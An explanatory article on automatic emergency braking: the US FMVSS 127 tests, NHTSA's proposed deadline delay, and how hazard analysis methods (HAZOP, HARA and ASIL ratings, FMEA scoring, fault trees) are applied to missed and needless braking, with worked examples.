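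Suppose a carmaker uses the dry figure and buys sensors that detect a stationary van at 62 metres. On a dry road, the car just stops in time. On a wet road, it has 48 metres left when the brakes engage, but decelerating at 5 m/s² only slows it from 100 to 61 km/h before it hits the van. The sensors, software and brakes have all met their specifications. The carmaker has at least two ways to fix this. It can buy sensors with a longer range or, in a driverless car, limit the speed to about 81 km/h in the wet. Having this choice is a practical reason not to specify a particular sensor in the top-level requirement.

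Always assuming a wet road would not solve the problem, because on a dry road the car would start braking 29 metres, or about a second, too early, and some of that braking would be unnecessary.

### Braking in time without braking needlessly

The two inverted hazards therefore conflict, and they conflict more as speed increases. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves 2 metres to the side in about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the time a car needs for braking grows with speed. At 30 km/h on a dry road, with half a second of delay, AEB has to trigger braking about 1.0 seconds before the impact, when it is almost too late to swerve anyway. At 100 km/h it has to do so 2.2 seconds before, while the driver still has more than a second to start swerving. Some of the braking AEB does in that second will be needless, but if it waits, it cannot avoid every crash.

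Darkness makes the conflict worse. Waiting helps the software tell a pedestrian from a shadow, because a faint shape usually becomes clearer as the car gets closer, but at 100 km/h the car travels almost 3 metres every tenth of a second. AEB could wait longer if it braked harder, but the tyres and the risk of injuring passengers limit how hard it can brake.

FMVSS 127 sets requirements on both sides. AEB must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when another vehicle is ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h when a pedestrian is. Within those ranges the rule has tests that a car must pass, and these are the main ones, according to eCFR:

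| Situation | Car's speed | Light | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, driver does not brake | 10–80 km/h | Day | No contact |
| Stationary car ahead, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 km/h | Day | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark | No contact |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day | No contact |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark | No contact |
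| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Day | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |
| Two parked cars with a gap between them | 80 km/h | Day | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking |

The tests use dummies in place of people. "Dark" means no more than 0.2 lux, roughly moonlight, and testers try low and high beams separately. At 145 km/h, AEB has to apply the brakes, but no test requires the car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

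The test with the child dummy leaves very little time to brake. The dummy walks at 5 km/h, and the parked cars may be as close as 2.2 metres to the path of the test car's centre. At that distance, the dummy comes into view about 1.6 seconds before impact, when a car doing 50 km/h is about 22 metres away. With half a second of delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop. The remaining 3 metres allow about 0.2 seconds of extra delay. In practice the margin is slightly larger, because the dummy keeps walking and may be out of the way before a braking car arrives.

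The tests for needless braking are easy by comparison. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over a trench, which can reflect radar strongly enough to look like an obstacle. In the other, it drives between parked cars 4.5 metres apart, which leaves an ordinary car more than a metre on each side. Both are sensible tests, but they are the only two, and both take place in daylight, away from the bridges and overhead signs that are a familiar source of false alarms. A car that often braked for shadows could still pass. The 0.25 g limit is about 2.5 m/s², so a car that lost 10 mph over three seconds, like some of the Teslas in the complaints, would be within it even if this happened during the test.

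The rule also assumes favourable road and weather conditions. The tests require a dry, even surface with a friction coefficient of 1.02, which allows a deceleration of about 10 m/s² with the standard test tyre. They also require that there is no rain or fog and that the sun is not low and straight ahead. The same conditions apply to the general requirement that AEB must work, so the rule does not require a car to brake for anyone in the rain. Most cars that pass will presumably brake in the rain anyway, but how well they brake is up to the carmaker.

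### The proposed delay

The argument over the rule's deadline also concerns both sides of the rule. The transport department issued the rule in May 2024. That November, according to the Federal Register, it clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with the hidden child, but rejected the other changes petitioners had requested. A court challenge to the rule is on hold. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that in March 2026 the department told the court it planned to give carmakers two more years for the "challenging aspects of the standard".

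NHTSA published the proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. It is not yet a final rule, so the 2029 deadline still applies. One reason for the proposed delay is the trouble that 2025 cars had in preliminary tests. Another, given by the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, is that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency also wants to clarify how far test speeds may vary and set out how to check that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

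In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. It argues that the industry had more than five years to comply and still has almost three, and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It also finds it odd that the Department of Transportation is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

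The 90 percent figure is weak evidence, because "some form of AEB" includes systems that only take 10 mph off the car's speed, far less than the rule requires. The argument about time is better. Cars designed for 2029 may pass the tests even though cars designed for 2025 fail them. NHTSA has a stronger case if carmakers could pass on time only by making their systems brake earlier and on less evidence, because the rule's two tests for needless braking would catch little of the resulting harm. But the agency is still collecting the data on false activations needed to determine whether this is true.

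The harm from waiting is also uncertain. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety cite the agency's own conservative estimate that the rule will save hundreds of lives a year. A two-year delay would not cause that many additional deaths in each year, because new cars replace old ones slowly and many will have a weaker form of AEB anyway. However, cars sold in those two years will stay on the road for a decade or more, and any built to a lower standard because of the delay will mostly keep their original braking systems.

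## What a hazard analysis method does: finding and rating hazards

Hazard analysis methods are repeatable procedures for finding hazards, their causes, or both, and for deriving safety requirements from them. The two hazards of an emergency brake, getting too close and braking unnecessarily, are easy to think of, but those of an unfamiliar system may not be. Engineers also use these methods to decide how much work each hazard deserves, which they have to do even for the brake.

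Analysts start with a model of the system, which may be a one-page description or a full set of design drawings, and an assumption about how accidents happen. They go through the parts if they assume that accidents begin with a broken part, or the commands if they assume that accidents begin with a wrong command. The model and the assumption both limit what they can find. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives the car in motorway traffic jams, and uses potholes as an example of this problem. If nobody has specified that the car must slow down on a bad surface, analysts working from ISO 26262 will find no malfunction involving potholes and will write no requirement about them.

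A hazard analysis produces a list of safety requirements and documents showing how the analysts derived them. In the university lecture course *Systems of High Safety and Security*, Lüth (2025) points out that nobody can formally prove such a list correct, because the analysis starts from an informal idea of safety. Other people can only review it, so the methods rely heavily on standard tables and forms.

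### Three jobs and two directions

Analysts identify hazards, rate them so that the worst get the most attention, and trace their causes. No common method is equally good at all three.

| Method | Main job | Direction of reasoning | How an accident is assumed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Identifying hazards, with a first look at causes | Both ways from a deviation | Something departs from the design intent |
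| HARA | Identifying and rating hazards | Cause to effect | A malfunction occurs in a bad situation |
| FMEA | Tracing causes | Cause to effect | A component fails |
| Fault tree | Tracing causes | Effect to cause | Several events combine |
| STPA | Identifying hazards and tracing causes | Effect to cause | A controller gives an unsafe command |

Analysts using an inductive, or bottom-up, method pick a fault and work out what it would do, while those using a deductive, or top-down, method pick a hazard and look for whatever could cause it. Lüth notes that top-down methods are good at finding causes and spend no time on harmless faults, but are bad at revealing hazards that analysts have not already listed. Bottom-up methods have the opposite strengths.

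Engineers therefore often combine methods. In a study of automated lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, NHTSA used HAZOP, FMEA and STPA within the ISO 26262 process. The study produced five safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements.

### HAZOP on the brake command

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. Analysts write down the design intent for one part of the system, then apply a fixed list of guide words to it, each suggesting a different way to depart from that intent. For a pipe, the guide words "no", "more" and "less" lead them to consider what happens if there is no flow, or more or less flow than intended. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, recommends the same procedure for software once a reasonably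 detailed design exists.

For AEB, the design intent might be that the controller promptly sends a brake command of the required strength when the car is inside the collision imminent braking distance. The following table applies six guide words to this intent.

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No command, although a van is ahead | The car hits the van unless the driver brakes | The detector missed the van |
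| More | The command is stronger than necessary | Passengers are hurt, or the vehicle behind hits the car | The software underestimated the gap |
| Less | The command is too weak | The car hits the van at reduced speed | The software overestimated the gap |
| Early | The command comes before it is needed | The car brakes while the driver is about to steer around the van | The software took a dry road for a wet one |
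| Late | The command comes when the car can no longer stop | The car hits the van at reduced speed | The software took a wet road for a dry one |
| Other than | The command comes with nothing ahead | The vehicle behind hits the car | The detector took a shadow for an obstacle |

The rows for "more", "early" and "other than" describe cases in which the brakes work, so a team looking only for brake failures would probably miss them.

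"Other than" is a catch-all, so analysts have to decide for themselves what it covers. Lüth gives a list for software that has a separate word, "commission", for an output that should not have occurred at all. The list also separates wrong values that the receiver can detect from those it cannot. For example, the brakes can reject a command for 140 percent of braking force, but they cannot detect that a command for 60 percent should have been for 90.

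Because analysts consider one deviation at a time, they can miss combinations. Suppose the designers allow a margin of 4 metres at 100 km/h on a dry road. A command that comes a tenth of a second late uses up 2.8 metres of it, and brakes that achieve 7.5 m/s² instead of 8 use up 3.2. Either deviation alone looks harmless in the table, but together they exceed the margin and the car hits the van. VDA acknowledges that HAZOP is weak on interactions between components, and that its success depends heavily on the moderator and the participating experts. HAZOP also doesn't rate the six rows, so a slightly early command looks as important as a missing one.

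### HARA and its three ratings

Carmakers rate hazards with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262. According to VDA, HARA requires only a vehicle-level description of the function, so a team can do it before anyone designs the software.

The team lists malfunctions, often using guide words, and pairs each one with the driving situations where it might matter. Each pair is a hazardous event. *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system* (Abidi Nasri, 2018) summarises a Daimler analysis of a car's electric window, with four malfunctions and seven situations. A window that will not open matters when the car has fallen into water, but not in city traffic.

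The team then rates each event for severity, exposure and controllability. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes from the standard's first edition:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
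| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

The team rates exposure by how often the driving situation occurs, such as being on a motorway with someone close behind, regardless of how often the brake malfunctions. Controllability covers everyone who could prevent the harm, including other road users. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that the team must also ignore any safety mechanisms inside the system, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be.

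The three ratings determine the ASIL. The standard has a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good practice is enough. A zero for any of the three ratings also means no ASIL is necessary, whatever the sum.

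### Missed braking and needless braking

Suppose AEB does not brake as the car closes on stopped traffic on a motorway. People can die in such a crash, so the severity is S3. Drivers close on slower or stopped traffic on almost every trip, which makes the exposure E4. Nearly all of them brake without help, so a team might rate the controllability C1. The three numbers add up to 8, which gives ASIL B, and the safety goal could be "AEB shall brake in time to avoid hitting traffic ahead".

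Suppose AEB brakes fully at 120 km/h with nothing ahead, and another car is following one second behind. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, at 8 m/s², the cars collide with a speed difference of 43 km/h. That could kill someone, so the severity is again S3. People follow this closely all the time on busy motorways, which suggests E4. Few drivers could react fast enough to avoid the crash, which suggests C3. The sum is 10, or ASIL D. The safety goal could be "AEB shall not brake harder than is comfortable unless there is something to brake for".

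| Hazardous event | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for stopped traffic | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| The same, if 5% of drivers have come to rely on AEB | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| The same, in a car without a driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Full braking for nothing, car one second behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same, if the team thinks 95% of following drivers would cope | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| The same, if the team also thinks such close following happens only monthly | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |

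These ratings are illustrative, but published ones are similar. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking under ASIL D and others under C. Missed braking gets a lower rating only because the driver has a brake pedal. When the pedal itself works electrically, the driver has no comparable backup. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that such a system must guarantee gentle braking at ASIL D. Hard braking generally gets a lower level, presumably because drivers need it less often.

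Each safety goal has its own ASIL, so for the same emergency brake, the goal of preventing missed obstacles can be rated B and the goal of preventing false braking D. Engineers can make false braking rarer by requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes, but the car will then miss more real obstacles. With these ratings, ISO 26262 has stricter requirements for preventing false braking than for preventing misses.

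Another option is to limit what a false command can do. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which a sudden, violent steering movement would rate ASIL D. A simple limit on steering force prevents that, and the driver can handle the weaker errors that remain. If AEB could slow the car by at most 20 km/h, the speed difference with the car behind would stay at about 20 km/h or less. But a car travelling at 80 km/h would then hit a stationary van at 60 km/h, and so would fail the US tests.

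A difference of one ASIL matters to a carmaker because it affects cost. Khastgir and colleagues give the example of testing whether the finished code behaves like the design model, which ISO 26262 recommends at ASIL A and B but highly recommends at C and D. They add that the expense gives the industry an ongoing incentive to prefer lower ratings.

Exposure is probably the easiest rating to push down, because it depends on how narrowly the team describes the situation. "On a motorway with a car close behind" may be E4, while "on a motorway at night in the rain with a lorry close behind" may be E2, which lowers the overall rating from D to B. If a team splits motorway driving into enough such cases, every one of them is rare. Werling and colleagues avoid some of this by including only the details that change the consequences. For example, they leave out rain at this stage, even though it may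 make a detector more likely to miss a pedestrian, because it doesn't change what happens to the pedestrian if the car fails to brake.

Driver inattention poses a similar problem for missed braking. A team can count it under controllability (E4, C1) or include it in the situation, where a distracted driver closing on a queue is rare but cannot avoid the crash (E2, C3). Both ratings give ASIL B. If the team lowers the exposure rating for inattention but still assumes an alert driver, it gets E2 and C1, which gives QM.

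HARA can give a low rating to a system that is needed only in rare situations. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applies HARA to emergency evasive manoeuvres and gets QM or ASIL A for some scenarios because they hardly ever occur. The paper concludes that a standard HARA cannot determine the safety goal for such a system. This criticism is fair if the low rating leads engineers to build the system carelessly, since nobody will notice that it doesn't work until it is needed.

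### How much experts disagree

Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently experts apply the ratings. Twelve people with experience of automotive safety assessments, in three groups of four, rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes without reason. The exercise had four 25-minute rounds, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third.

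In the first round, the three groups rated the collision ASIL A, B and C. In the second, two groups rated it C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. Ratings for needless braking ranged from QM to B in the first round and from QM to A in the second.

The researchers then gave the groups rules that based severity on the type of obstacle and the speeds involved, and controllability on speed, distance, deceleration and the time left before a collision. In the third round, the groups still gave three different ASILs for each event. In the fourth, they all rated needless braking ASIL A but still disagreed about the collision by up to two levels.

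The groups agreed on the ASIL for needless braking, but not on all the ratings behind it. One group rated severity a class higher than the others did, so it must have rated exposure or controllability lower. The researchers had provided no rules for rating exposure because they were almost certain that everyone would choose E4. But for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than severity or controllability ratings.

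The groups blamed differences in experience, culture and assumptions about where the pod would operate. The workshop may exaggerate the problem, because a real team would have more than 25 minutes and know more about its vehicle, and because "controllability" is awkward to apply to a pod with no pedals. But most participants were specialists, several had taken part in the ISO 26262 committee's discussions, and none had a budget that could have influenced their ratings.

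Rules can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. Under some of the workshop's rules, a pod moving at 11 to 16 km/h is rated easier to control than a slower one with the same distance and time to spare, which is hard to believe. Khastgir and colleagues say they have not yet established whether their rules are valid.

### Rating by simulation

Another response is to calculate the ratings. Sini and Violante (2020) did this for an emergency brake that fails to brake, in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*. They ran twelve scenarios from European and American test procedures in a driving simulator. The emergency brake was disabled, and the driver got no warning and never braked.

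They rated severity by the difference in speed at impact, with S3 starting at 36 km/h, and controllability by the time to collision. Less than 3 seconds was C3, 3 to 4 seconds was C2, and anything longer was C1. The simulator could not determine exposure, so they set it to E4 by hand in all twelve scenarios. Seven scenarios were rated ASIL B, three QM, one ASIL A and one ASIL D. They assigned ASIL B to the goal of braking for obstacles.

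This makes the rating repeatable, since anyone with the same simulator and thresholds will get the same result. But much of the judgement now lies in choosing the thresholds. One of the QM scenarios ends in an impact at 25 km/h, and at 26 it would have been ASIL A. The time limits are more doubtful. Sini and Violante say they are considering a driver who relies on the system and isn't watching the road. Yet they rate the event C1, meaning 99 percent of drivers would avoid the harm, as long as at least 4 seconds remain. In the seven ASIL B scenarios, the driver has between 4.3 and 9.3 seconds. If only 95 percent of such drivers looked up in time, all seven would be ASIL C.

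In the scenario rated D, both cars are doing 50 km/h, 12 metres apart, when the one in front brakes hard, and the crash happens at 41 km/h. Sini and Violante set this result aside as predictable misuse, because the driver chose to follow so closely. But their description of HARA includes foreseeable incorrect use, and a gap of 12 metres at 50 km/h, a little under a second, is common in traffic. With the emergency brake working, the simulated car avoided this crash, so the driver loses that protection when the brake fails. According to Abidi Nasri, a safety goal covering several events takes the highest of their ASILs, which here would be D.

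Sini and Violante did not simulate needless braking, which would require assumptions about how closely other drivers follow and how fast they react. Data on both exist, and *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) uses distributions of them for two cars travelling at 30 m/s. It divides gaps of 40 to 50 metres into 10 intervals and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds into 17, and calculates the worst collision speed for each of the 170 combinations. For instance, a gap of 41 to 42 metres with a reaction time of 1.0 to 1.1 seconds has a probability of 0.026. Weighting each speed by the probability of its combination gives an expected collision speed.

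This replaces a hand-picked class with data, but very different risks can have the same average. A 10 percent chance of a bump at 10 km/h and a 1 percent chance of a crash at 100 km/h both give an average of 1 km/h.

### Using probabilities instead of classes

Werling and colleagues go further and replace the three classes with probabilities. For a hazard that arises when the system has to react to something, they calculate the rate of injuries as

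$$\lambda_{i,s} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the situation occurs per hour, $p_b$ the probability that the system then behaves hazardously, $p_c$ the probability that this leads to a collision and $p_i$ the probability that the collision injures someone. Exposure, controllability and severity correspond roughly to $\lambda_s$, $p_c$ and $p_i$.

Suppose a driverless car has to brake hard for a stopped vehicle once in 1,000 hours, half of all missed reactions lead to a collision, and one collision in ten injures someone severely or fatally. If the car never reacted, it would have 5 collisions with severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 hours. In an example with invented figures, Werling and colleagues put the rate for human drivers in traffic jams at 1.5 per 10 million hours, so the car's rate from this situation alone would be more than 300 times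 as high. If the carmaker allows this situation to contribute at most 1 percent of the human rate, the car may miss at most about one stopped vehicle in 33,000.

Needless braking can happen at any moment, not only when there is something to react to, so its formula is slightly different. The team multiplies the share of driving time spent in the situation by the number of needless brakings per hour in that situation, then by $p_c$ and $p_i$ as before. A requirement on needless braking therefore limits how often it happens per hour, while one on missed braking limits misses per encounter.

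Engineers can apply the same arithmetic when nothing has malfunctioned. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), analyses under ISO 21448 use the S, E and C classes from ISO 26262, and engineers can then set an upper limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour in a given situation.

The estimates in the formula may be wrong, but disagreements about them become easier to settle. Two engineers who disagree about whether a situation is E3 or E4 can check how often it occurs in data from customers' cars. Multiplying the factors can still mislead when they share a cause. Fog can make the system miss a stopped car and also make the collision harder for anyone else to prevent. In such cases, Werling and colleagues use cautious estimates or split the situation up, and later model the dangerous ones in more detail.

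Werling and colleagues also keep the integrity levels. A carmaker can test how often a detector misses a stopped car, but they know of no widely accepted way to measure the probability of a programming error. They therefore convert the permitted probability into an integrity level for the programmers to meet.

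## Tracing hazards to component failures: FMEA and fault trees

A HARA identifies which hazardous events need the most work, but not what inside the car could cause them. Engineers have long used two methods to find those causes, FMEA and fault trees. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), FMEA dates from 1949 and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces fault trees to a 1961 study of a missile launch control system.

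### An FMEA worksheet

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They wanted to compare the method with STPA, but their worksheet is also a good example of FMEA on its own. They list five steps:

1. Divide the system into subsystems and components.
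2. Write down what each component is supposed to do.
3. For each function, list the ways it can go wrong (the failure modes), with their possible causes and their effects.
4. Rate the severity of the effect, how often the failure occurs and how hard its cause is to detect. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN).
5. Decide how to prevent the failure or limit the harm.

VDA describes the German and American carmakers' current version of FMEA, which has seven steps because it adds planning at the start and documentation at the end.

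The effect of a failure at one level is the failure mode at the next level up. For example, if a worn seal leaks fluid, the brake actuator loses pressure. This causes weak braking, which is the brake system's failure mode, and the effect on the car is a possible crash. An analyst can therefore trace the failure of a single component to an injury it could cause.

The worksheet of Sulaman and colleagues has 21 rows. These are two of them, slightly reworded:

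| Row | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Switching from automatic to manual braking fails | Software defect in handling events or queues | Improper braking, possible crash | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 |
| 21 | An attacker poses as a sensor | Encryption problem or security breach | System unreliable and potentially unsafe | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 |

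Each rating goes from 1 to 5, so the RPN ranges from 1 to 125. A severity of 5 means a potential crash. Detectability concerns engineers' reviews and tests before the car goes on sale, not whether the car detects a fault on the road.

The paper contradicts itself about the detectability scale. In its description of the method, 5 means that engineers are very likely to detect the cause, but in the worksheet a higher number means that the cause is harder to detect. Row 9, for example, gets a 4 because reviews and tests have only a 20 to 39 percent chance of finding the defect. The worksheet's direction makes sense, since a fault that slips through testing is more dangerous and should raise the RPN. Barsalou also describes the scale backwards in one place.

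Teams normally deal with the highest RPNs first. Here row 9 and two others have the highest RPN, 80, and the attacker row has the lowest, 15. Sulaman and colleagues call that 15 misleading because a successful attack could be as severe as anything else on the list.

It is less clear that the attack's RPN of 15 is too low. The worksheet's occurrence ratings correspond to 10 percent for the failed switch to manual braking and 0.01 percent for the attack. If those percentages are right, the failed switch is 1,000 times as likely, although its occurrence rating is only four times as high. After allowing for the chance that testing finds the cause, it is roughly 1,400 times as likely to reach the road, but its RPN is only about five times as high. The multiplication therefore makes the attack look more important than the percentages would. The 0.01 percent estimate is a better reason to distrust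 the 15, because attackers choose when to act, and someone who finds a way into one car can probably use it on every car of that model.

### Why ranks should not be multiplied

The ratings are ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that multiplication makes sense only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as metres or seconds. Celsius has equal steps but no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ranks have neither equal steps nor a true zero.

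Relabelling the severity classes can change which problem a team fixes first, even if the car and the order of the classes stay the same. In the worksheet, faulty signals from the vehicle's sensors score 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, and a slow operating system, which could cause a crash, scores 5 × 2 × 4 = 40. If the team labels its worst severity class 10 instead of 5, the operating system scores 80 and the team would fix it before the sensors.

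Carmakers usually rate on scales from 1 to 10. Wheeler counts 1,000 possible combinations of ratings but only 120 different RPNs, so very different problems can get the same RPN. Five-point scales give 125 combinations and 30 RPNs. Wheeler describes two problems that both score 360. One is a dangerous failure that occurs without warning in about one car in three, but that engineers have a fairly good chance of catching during design. The other is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that engineers cannot catch.

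People who use RPNs know about this problem. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on checks in particle therapy for cancer, uses RPNs but concedes that claims such as "twice the risk" lack formal validity and that averaging several people's ratings is not justified either. Adding the three HARA ratings to get an ASIL would be open to the same objection if engineers relied on the addition, but this shortcut only reproduces a table that a committee had already agreed on.

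The older car industry procedure prevented the worst mistakes by requiring teams to look at any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). Wheeler proposes writing the three ratings side by side as a code instead of multiplying them, so that every potential crash ranks above every lesser problem. Row 9 becomes 544, the operating system 524, the attacker 513 and the sensor signals 344.

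This also has a drawback, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Wheeler's article. A serious failure that is common and impossible to detect (455) ranks below a slightly worse one that almost never happens and is easy to catch (511). Most engineers would probably want to fix the common, undetectable failure first.

### Action Priority

In June 2019, VDA and its American counterpart AIAG published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with a method called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). The team still gives three ratings from 1 to 10, but then looks up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most in the table and detection least.

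As Barsalou explains, a High means the team must improve the design or its controls, or document a strong justification for not doing so. A Medium means it should do one or the other, and a Low requires nothing. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 10, 6 and 2 give an RPN of 120, as do ratings of 2, 6 and 10. The first combination is a threat to life that testing would probably catch and gets a High, while the second is a problem customers barely notice and gets a Low.

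Barsalou also generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings to check whether the new method would save work. Of these, 5,141 needed action with an RPN threshold of 100. Under Action Priority, 3,199 were High and 2,076 were Medium, so a team that acts on both has about as much to do as before, though not on all the same items. Of the combinations rated Low, 625 had an RPN of at least 100, and 249 of those rated High had an RPN below 100. The simulation makes every combination equally common, which is not true of real worksheets, so the proportions in practice could be quite different.

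The lookup table avoids the bad arithmetic, but it is coarse. If we double the ratings in the collision avoidance worksheet to fit the ten-point scales, the faulty sensor signals and the slow operating system both get a High, so the team still has to decide which to tackle first. The attacker gets a Medium, but would get a Low if its occurrence rating were 1 instead of 2. The table gives a Low to everything with an occurrence of 1, even a failure that could kill someone and that no test would find. That is reasonable for a mechanical fault that the design has made impossible, but the occurrence rating for an attacker is a guess, and the priority shouldn't depend on it so heavily.

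Teams using the American FMEA standard, J1739, can still choose between the RPN and Action Priority, according to Barsalou. The current version of the standard, SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), lists January 2021 as the date of its last revision.

A scoring rule can't correct a poor entry in the worksheet. Row 5 covers errors by the radar and camera, and scores only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, the second-lowest RPN on the sheet. Its severity is moderate because the listed effect is that the driver gets no warning. But automatic braking also depends on the radar and camera, so if they miss an obstacle, the car doesn't brake either. With a severity of 5, the row would score 30, and under Wheeler's code it would move from near the bottom of the list to above the attacker's row.

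Row 5 also treats the camera and radar as one item. A team could give each its own row, but because FMEA considers one failure at a time, the team might then judge each failure harmless on the grounds that the other sensor would still detect the obstacle. To find out what happens when both sensors miss the obstacle, engineers need a method that handles combinations of failures.

### Building a fault tree

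A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and breaks it down into causes until it reaches events that need no further explanation, called basic events. Gates connect the levels. An event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

For the emergency brake, take the top event "no automatic braking when a collision is imminent". Suppose the car has a camera and a radar, and either is enough to trigger braking. A simple tree looks like this:

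- **No automatic braking when a collision is imminent** (OR)
  - Both sensors miss the object (AND)
    - The camera misses the object
    - The radar misses the object
  - The controller fails
  - The brake actuator fails

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. "The camera misses the object and the controller fails" is a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because a controller failure alone causes the top event. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) treats each minimal cut set as a minimal cause of the top event.

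Jahanian describes a standard procedure for finding these sets. The analyst starts with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs, putting the inputs of an OR gate on separate lines and those of an AND gate on one line. In the brake's tree, the OR gate at the top gives three lines: "both sensors miss", "controller fails" and "actuator fails". The AND gate then turns the first line into "camera misses, radar misses". No gates remain, so the minimal cut sets are the two sensors together, the controller alone and the actuator alone.

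Engineers can use this list even without failure probabilities. If a set has only one member, that part's failure alone disables automatic braking. The list therefore shows that the car has a backup for its sensors but not for its controller or actuator.

### Calculating the probability

The following figures are invented. When the brake is needed, each sensor misses the object 1 time in 100, and the controller and the actuator each fail 1 time in 100,000. We assume for now that the four failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of another.

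For the AND gate, we multiply. The probability that both sensors miss the object is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. For the OR gate, we add the probabilities of the three minimal cut sets:

$$0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00012$$

The brake therefore does nothing in about one imminent collision in 8,300. Adding slightly overstates the result, because it counts an occasion twice if, for example, the controller and the actuator both fail. The exact formula is one minus the probability that none of the cut sets occurs:

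$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)(1 - 0.00001)(1 - 0.00001) \approx 0.000119998$$

The difference is about two in a billion, so engineers normally just add when the probabilities are this small.

The sensors account for five-sixths of the total even though the car has two of them. Halving the controller's failure rate would reduce the total by only 4 percent, while halving one sensor's misses would reduce it by 42 percent.

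### When the sensors fail together

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. Heavy rain can block a camera's view and weaken a radar's signal at the same time. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as rain, that makes both sensors miss the object. The shared cause then occurs on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of occasions. The remaining misses, 0.009 for each sensor, are still independent. In the tree, the shared cause is a new basic event directly under the top OR gate and forms a minimal cut set by itself.

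| Minimal cut set | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar miss separately | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 |
| Heavy rain blinds both | – | 0.001 |
| Controller fails | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Brake actuator fails | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 0.00012 | about 0.0011 |

The brake now does nothing in about one imminent collision in 900, roughly nine times as often as before, although neither sensor on its own has become less reliable. Rain alone accounts for more than 90 percent of these failures. With this shared cause, the radar misses about 11 percent of the objects that the camera misses, compared with 1 percent if the sensors were independent.

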